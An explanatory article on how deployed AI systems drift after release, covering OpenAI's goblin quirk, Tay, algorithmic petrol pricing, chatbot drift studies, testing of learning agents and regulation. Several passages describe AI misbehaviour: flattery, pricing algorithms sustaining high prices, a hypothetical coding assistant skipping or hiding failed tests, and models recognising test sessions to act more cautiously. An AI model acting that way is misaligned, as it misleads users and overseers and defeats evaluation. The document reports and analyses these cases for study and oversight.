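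OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that this instruction became public, in files that OpenAI had posted for Codex, before the company explained the reason for it. OpenAI's explanation includes a command for removing the instruction.

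OpenAI's account is much fuller than companies usually give, and it relies on rewards, training data and traffic that outsiders can't see. Its explanation of the spread beyond Nerdy is the weakest part, because two rates that rise together in one training run might have a common cause, such as another reward that favoured whimsical language. Training a second copy without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers.

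### What is known about Tay

Much less is public about Tay, the best-known early case. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft said that a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning, although people often cite it as a model that hostile users retrained.

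Tay also produced offensive replies that were not simple repetitions. Microsoft had advertised it as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, but never published a technical account of how this worked. The conversations may have changed Tay's weights, a store of phrases, or only the context of each exchange, so the incident is poor evidence about live weight updates. It is still good evidence that strangers will attack a system that copies them.

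### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Outsiders can sometimes learn more when a system's actions are public. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. Software that adjusts prices in response to sales and competitors became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price reports to study what happened to the stations' margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices).

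No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarize the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors' changes, how it responded to crude oil price shocks, and how it responded to local weather shocks. For each marker, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break in the station's behaviour. If at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

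Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. An energetic manager might buy the software and also find other ways to earn more. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's support for the software shouldn't depend on one station's manager. This wouldn't help if a brand changed its general pricing strategy when it introduced the software.

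On this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. Where one of two stations adopted, the 2021 version of the study by Assad and colleagues found no change. A trial of the software at a single station would therefore have missed the effect if people set the prices at competing stations.

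The 2021 version also found that margins started rising about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. From then on, a station was more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. Software that had learned to make undercutting unprofitable might behave this way.

The figures depend somewhat on the markers. The 2021 version, which used three markers instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9% on average. Its estimate for two-station markets where both stations had adopted was 38%, close to the later estimate, so that result is more convincing than the average.

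Nobody outside the software companies knows how these programs learn. Assad and colleagues found one fairly detailed description, of a program by the Danish company a2i Systems. The program collects data such as prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to predict the outcome of a price, and sets prices to meet the station's goals. The description omits how the program learns and whether it ever tries a price that looks worse to see what happens. Both details matter because, according to the theory the researchers cite, reinforcement learning that experiments and values future profit can arrive at collusion, while programs that only predict from competitors' past responses and maximize today's profit can't.

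It is unclear whether a2i's program was used in Germany. A German trade magazine wrote in December 2017 that the program had been available there since the summer, and Harrington (2024) describes it as widely adopted, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market. The price data also can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program or different ones. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software, which would at least answer this second question.

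### Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

Simulations avoid this problem, because the researchers write the learning rule themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two sellers compete, each using Q-learning. A seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices. It kept a table with a value for every price in every situation, 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values in all, and after each round updated the value *Q* of the price it had just charged:

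*Q* ← (1 − *α*) · *Q* + *α* · (profit + *δ* · best *Q* in the new situation)

Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ*, which was 0.95, is the discount factor for future profit. The sellers first chose prices at random, then gradually experimented less. They couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate.

The researchers measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of settings, the sellers ended up between 70% and 90%. If each seller would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, 80% means a profit of 140. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

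High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues checked this by giving future profits less weight, which should make punishment useless. With a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little extra profit.

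The main difficulty in applying this to real markets is that the sellers' behaviour settles slowly. In a typical setting, it took 850,000 rounds on average. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would need 233 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed it every minute would need 1.6 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices start to rise much earlier.

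Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) find in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter for a firm's goals. The simulations also assume that competitors commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative rule the researchers consider does better. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate their software this closely, and competition law already covers such agreements. The researchers see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms that were not designed to collude.

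The German margins rose within about a year, far too soon for Q-learning that starts from nothing. The software may have had a head start, since developers typically train it on past prices and sales before a station uses it. It's also possible that learning had little to do with the increase. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that simple algorithms can raise prices without any collusion. If a station's software matches every cut within minutes, a competitor gains almost nothing by cutting, and a fixed rule is enough for that. Shell had in fact introduced such a rule in Germany in 2015, when it promised holders of its loyalty card the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and average prices quickly went up. (Leaving out Shell's stations doesn't change Assad and colleagues' main findings.)

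The German study is good evidence that behaviour changed once competing stations had all adopted the software, but only weak evidence that the software learned this behaviour itself. The year's delay suggests learning, but it could also be the time station owners needed to trust the software and stop intervening.

### Measuring chatbots from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. In the best-known test, on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Many people took the drop in GPT-4's accuracy as proof that the model was getting worse.

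Half the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so about half its answers were correct. It had also stopped reasoning step by step, although it was told to, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. When the March version was asked for only a yes or no, it scored 59.6%. Much of the apparent decline in mathematical ability was therefore a change in how the model responded to the instruction to reason step by step.

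Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study's first version tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that both versions of GPT-4 mostly guessed, with the March version preferring "prime" and the June version "composite". The revised study added composite numbers and still found a large drop in accuracy. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas more than half of the composites in the revised study's range are even. A model that checks for easy factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the revised study's numbers and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

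Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its capabilities stay the same. A company that has built a product on the old behaviour may not care which of the two changed. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's code failed to run directly more often in June because the model had started to put extra text around it. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of this test didn't check whether the code was correct. In the revised version, the code also had to pass unit tests.

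That study compared two versions that OpenAI had released under separate dates, while *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over several months. ChatGPT's score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. The researchers saw notable changes from March to April and from June to July, but little change in between. This pattern suggests separate releases, since continuous training would more likely have produced gradual change, though monthly scores are too coarse to rule out small updates.

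More recently, researchers found that a model's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can point that name to a newer version, so a new release is a likely explanation.

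*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a stranger case, because it involved a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date, which served as the evaluator in an experiment on agents that adapt themselves. The researchers' measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs in June. They call a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a statistical test can't identify its cause. The zeros could also have occurred because GPT-4o's answers arrived in a slightly different format that the researchers' software failed to read.

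### How much change is noise

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question within a minute, so measuring drift requires a comparison in which the model has not changed. Kaplan calls this a null test, which involves asking the same model the same questions twice and measuring how much the results differ. If the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, with 1,000 answers each time, the number of misaligned answers would have risen from four to nine, which could easily happen by chance.

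*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares the scores chatbots gave the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the November midterm elections, including two runs on the same day. Every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, by an additional 0.08 to 0.20 points for presidential actions. After 25 days, four of the chatbots had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that usually separated them from other chatbots on the same day. Mistral's chatbot drifted by a full point because its system changed during the experiment.

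Some of the drift may be a reasonable response to events, since these chatbots could search the web and news about a president changes daily in the weeks before an election. The researchers also mention model updates and changes in routing (which model answers each request).

### Weights, instructions, memory or routing?

An outside observer sees only that a system's answers have changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible causes into three layers. Changes to the model layer affect the weights, for example by storing them at lower precision to save money. The system layer covers everything around the model, such as instructions, safety filters, tools, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and the service it sells to software developers, and switches between models mid-session.

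A change in how a product routes requests between models can look like retraining. If a product sends 80% of its requests to a model that flatters users in 5% of answers, and the rest to a model that does so in 20%, users get flattery in 8% of answers. If the company then splits requests evenly between the two, the rate rises to 12.5%, although neither model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses in its responses how it routed a request.

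A model's name is also often not enough to tell which version is in use. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers in the study offer versions with a date or number in the name, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot say which exact version the chatbot uses.

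During the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering between Saturday and early Monday by changing only its instructions. By Tuesday, it had changed the weights too. Somebody who tested ChatGPT before and after the first change might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had retrained it.

Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As long as the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore reveal a change that happened months earlier, and users would blame the more recent update.

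| What changed | Example | How an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal | Compare dated versions, with the same instructions and settings |
| Instructions | The ban on goblins in Codex | Remove the instruction, where the product allows it |
| Memory | Stored notes that made GPT-4o more flattering for some users | Repeat the request in a new account with no history |
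| Routing, or the version behind a name | "deepseek-chat" | Request a specific version by its date or number |
| Reasoning setting | Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen model | Test with reasoning both on and off |
| Information from outside | Chatbots that read election news | Switch off web search, or ask about settled matters |

People's impressions are less reliable than any of these checks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common explanation for the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it. A programmer who gives a coding assistant harder tasks every month may also see it fail more often, even if the assistant has not changed.

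Testing a dated version of a model rules out many other explanations for a change in behavior, but it can't reveal live training, because a fixed version doesn't learn from its users. Detecting live training from outside would require testing the ordinary service, where instructions, routing and memory can also change. Cursor's five-hour updates to Composer are publicly known because the company wrote about them. If a company made such updates without announcing them, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish them from repeated changes to the model's instructions.

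## How tests and rules handle a system that keeps learning

Developers can test a changing model more easily than outside observers can, because they know when they update it and can examine every checkpoint. But their results apply only to the version they tested. If a model is updated every five hours, a safety test that takes a week would give results for a version more than 30 updates old. If an agent also learns separately for each customer, there are thousands of versions at the same time.

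### One release, many different agents

Copies of a system that learn separately diverge, so each would need its own tests. If 10,000 teams each had an assistant that adapted once a day, and a full test took an hour, checking every new version would take 10,000 hours of testing a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update ideal but infeasible for such systems.

They divide an agent's behaviour into capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Ordinary use can change either. An assistant that helps a security researcher might learn how to exploit software flaws while getting better at legitimate work. A medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. An attacker could also deliberately change either, for instance by asking a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that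 gradually weaken the agent's refusals.

The software that monitors an agent can also go out of date. Developers usually calibrate it on the released version of the agent. If the agent keeps learning after release, the monitor may keep raising alarms about requests the agent now handles correctly, and it may miss new faults.

### Simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing trajectories, the paths an agent's behaviour takes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the agent through long simulated histories. They could write the requests themselves, have simulated users react to the agent, or let the agent choose its next task. Each copy would receive feedback and learn from it as it would in real use. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause each copy's learning and measure its capabilities and propensities.

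Testers might run copies of a coding assistant through six simulated months of work, some with careful programmers, some with programmers who never read the assistant's edits, and some with attackers. They would test the copies every week to measure how often each kind of history leads to behavior such as hiding failed tests.

The results would also be used to train a monitor that forecasts changes during real use. Each training example would combine a copy's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and its test results afterwards. The monitor could then estimate the chance that the refusals of a real team's assistant will fall below some limit within a month. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the copies with a 10% forecast cross the limit. Bigelow and colleagues have built a small version for in-context learning, which predicts how a language model's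 behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. The idea is still a proposal for agents that change their weights.

The number of simulated histories limits what the simulations can show. If none of 300 simulated copies fails, the evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of histories lead to failure. In a product with a million separate copies, almost 10,000 could still fail. The estimate also holds only if the simulated histories resemble the real ones.

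### Why forecasts may fail

Small differences between copies of a learning agent could grow quickly, as they do in weather systems. If a difference doubles every week, it is about 1,000 times as large after ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 3.3 weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues think agents could plausibly behave this way, but nobody has established how often they do.

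The simulations could also miss whole patterns of behaviour. A system can have several attractors, which are states that nearby paths lead into. One assistant might save a note in its first week that a project's tests are too slow to run. It then stops running them and never sees one fail, so it has no reason to delete the note. An identical assistant that catches a bug with a test in its first week might keep running tests for years. If every simulated history starts like the second assistant's, evaluators will never see the habit of skipping tests.

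Sensitivity to small differences and new attractors are both much easier to find than to rule out. Two copies of a system that start almost alike and end up far apart are enough to show sensitivity, and one unusual history can reveal a new attractor. But no number of histories without a problem proves that there are no exceptions, and attackers can look for them.

Developers could design agents to be easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that shrink differences between copies, limits on how much an agent learns before it pauses, and circuit breakers that stop or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. An agent designed to seek out novelty visits more of its possible states but is harder to predict, while one designed to avoid surprises is steadier but may get stuck in a bad habit. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to future work to connect these voluntary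 measures to regulation.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to the objection that perhaps no general-purpose agent can be made predictable enough. They accept that this is possible and say that only trials on today's systems can settle it. Others point out that users already build agents from released models in ways that no developer can test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as a further reason to study how agents develop. They say existing output filters will still catch clearly harmful answers but may detect a new ability or tendency too late.

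Another objection is that developers already fine-tune and attack models before release to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but those tests don't account for what a particular copy has experienced since release. Finally, researchers who study traditional online learning can retest a system after every step because it has a few well-defined tasks. This approach also works fairly well for a product like Composer, whose users all got the same checkpoint, but not for general-purpose agents with a separate history for each user. Forecasting therefore seems most valuable for agents that learn separately.

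### Limits on drift

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested four rules for models that learn in use:

- a limit on how far a model may move from the version that testers examined, with a new evaluation if it goes further
- detailed logs of what the model learned
- separation of the stable parts that carry safety behaviour from the parts that learn
- continuous certification, in which regulators can see the model's behaviour in real time

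It judged none of these fully developed, though developers and researchers have tried parts of the first three. Developers already use KL penalties, but to limit how far training moves a model, not to trigger new tests. OpenAI's records of rewards and training data helped it trace the cause of the goblins. Adapters keep new weights separate from old ones, but that alone didn't stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

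A drift limit also needs a measure of distance, and averaging that distance over all users can hide a large change that affects only a few. Suppose an update's only effect is that, for 2% of users, the model encourages a harmful habit in 50% of conversations instead of 1%. The KL divergence from the old version is 1.61 for those users but only 0.03 averaged over everyone. If the update instead raises the share of answers that open with a greeting from 50% to 65%, the divergence is 0.05. A limit of 0.04 on the average would therefore block the greeting update but allow the harmful one.

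The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch damage before behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track such features through training.

### What a release gate lets through

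A release gate is a set of tests that an update must pass before it reaches users, like the ones Cursor ran on each Composer checkpoint. How much a gate can stop depends on which version the developer compares the update with.

Take a model that solves 90% of the test tasks, and a gate that tolerates a loss of up to 0.2 percentage points compared with the previous version. If every update loses exactly 0.2 points, the score after *k* updates is

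90 − 0.2*k*.

After 50 updates, the model's score has fallen from 90% to 80%, even though every update passed the gate. At one update every five hours, this takes a little over ten days.

The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the original model. If the total allowed loss is one point, the gate rejects the sixth update, which scores 88.8%.

Statistical noise makes the fixed reference more important. By the usual standards for an A/B test, detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 89.8% takes about 350,000 tasks per version, while detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200. A gate that blocks only statistically significant declines will therefore miss most small losses. Comparing each new version with a fixed one measures the accumulated loss, which an ordinary test can detect once it is large enough.

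If the gate compared each update with the best score so far, it would reject good updates, because the best score is partly luck. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about two points too high on average. It's better to compare updates with one thoroughly tested reference version and keep its weights, so that the developer can run it again when the tests change. The gate also needs separate limits for important behaviours, since better coding could otherwise offset weaker refusals in the overall score.

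Gates work alongside other checks, which find different faults:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Loss of a measured skill or refusal, before users meet it | Habits that no test covers |
| Scheduled retesting | Slow decline since the reference version, including the effects of new notes or tools | A sudden change between two tests |
| Monitoring in use | New habits with visible effects, such as Composer's falling rate of edits | Harm that users like or don't notice |
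| Rollback | Nothing by itself; it ends a fault that somebody has found | Work that the faulty version has already done, and notes it has saved |

A weekly retest would find a sudden fault three and a half days late on average, or about 17 updates at Composer's pace. Testing more often would shorten the delay, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns from test sessions may come to recognise them and behave more cautiously in them than with real users. Developers should therefore keep test conversations out of the training data.

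Rolling back a model is harder with live training than it was for the GPT-4o update. A fault may start 40 updates before anyone notices it, so a developer that keeps only the last 20 checkpoints would have no copy from before the fault.

### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in some regulated products and software that ranks job applicants. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally qualify. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the requirements. Under *Article 43* (European Commission online edition), providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, with biometrics as the main exception.

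For systems that keep learning after release, *Article 15* in the Commission's edition requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs. Hiring software could create such a loop if it ranked one group of applicants too low, the employer hired few of them, and the provider then retrained the software on the careers of those hired. The Act doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. It's also unclear whether the duty covers an assistant that learns to flatter people, since flattery isn't bias in the usual sense.

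A change to the system may require a new conformity assessment. Under *Article 3* in the Commission's edition, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also be one. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* in the Commission's edition describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That could include learning through saved notes, but the text doesn't mention them.

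In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) interprets the exception as covering updates based on users' feedback only while the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider might document, for example, that monthly retraining will keep accuracy between 88% and 92%. Later versions are then compared with the system as originally assessed, so a drop to 80% would fall outside the plan even if it happened in small steps. However, the definition itself refers to "a change" and contains no rule for adding up small changes.

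Schnurr's paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes several cases that the law leaves unclear. In one, an employer periodically retrains hiring software on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different groups. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly.

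The Act also applies to each system separately. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its documented plan. But nobody has validated the second program on the new scores, so it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither program has undergone a substantial modification under the Act.

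The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds it unclear how this exemption applies to live training when a company sends some users to an unreleased version to collect their reactions.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. *Article 96*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

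High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company's system could therefore keep learning outside the rules as long as its updates don't significantly change its design. It would also have no original conformity assessment, and so no agreed list of planned changes to compare those updates with.

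### Medical devices and state laws in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices with AI software get approval for future changes in advance, as described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes in it without a separate authorization for each significant one (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*). The plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA first finalized the guidance in December 2024, with a new section on version control (RAPS, 2024).

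Here the regulator reviews the plan before the changes happen, whereas in the EU many providers would assess their own plans. This kind of review works best for a device with a narrow task, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The manufacturer can say in advance how it will retrain the software and how many tumours each version must find. Nobody could write an equally complete plan for a general-purpose agent that learns from everything its users ask.

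California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards this total, so a long period of live training could in principle take a model over the threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. A company could treat each five-hour checkpoint as too small a change to report, and the law has no explicit rule for when a hundred of these changes together count as a substantial modification.

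New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves much of the same decision to developers.

| Rules | What triggers a new assessment or report | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | How small changes add up, and how to treat systems that depend on each other |
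| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the approved plan | How to plan for an agent whose future tasks nobody can list |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model above the computing threshold | How much change is substantial, which large developers decide and explain |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably much the same as in California | Probably the same question of how much change is substantial |
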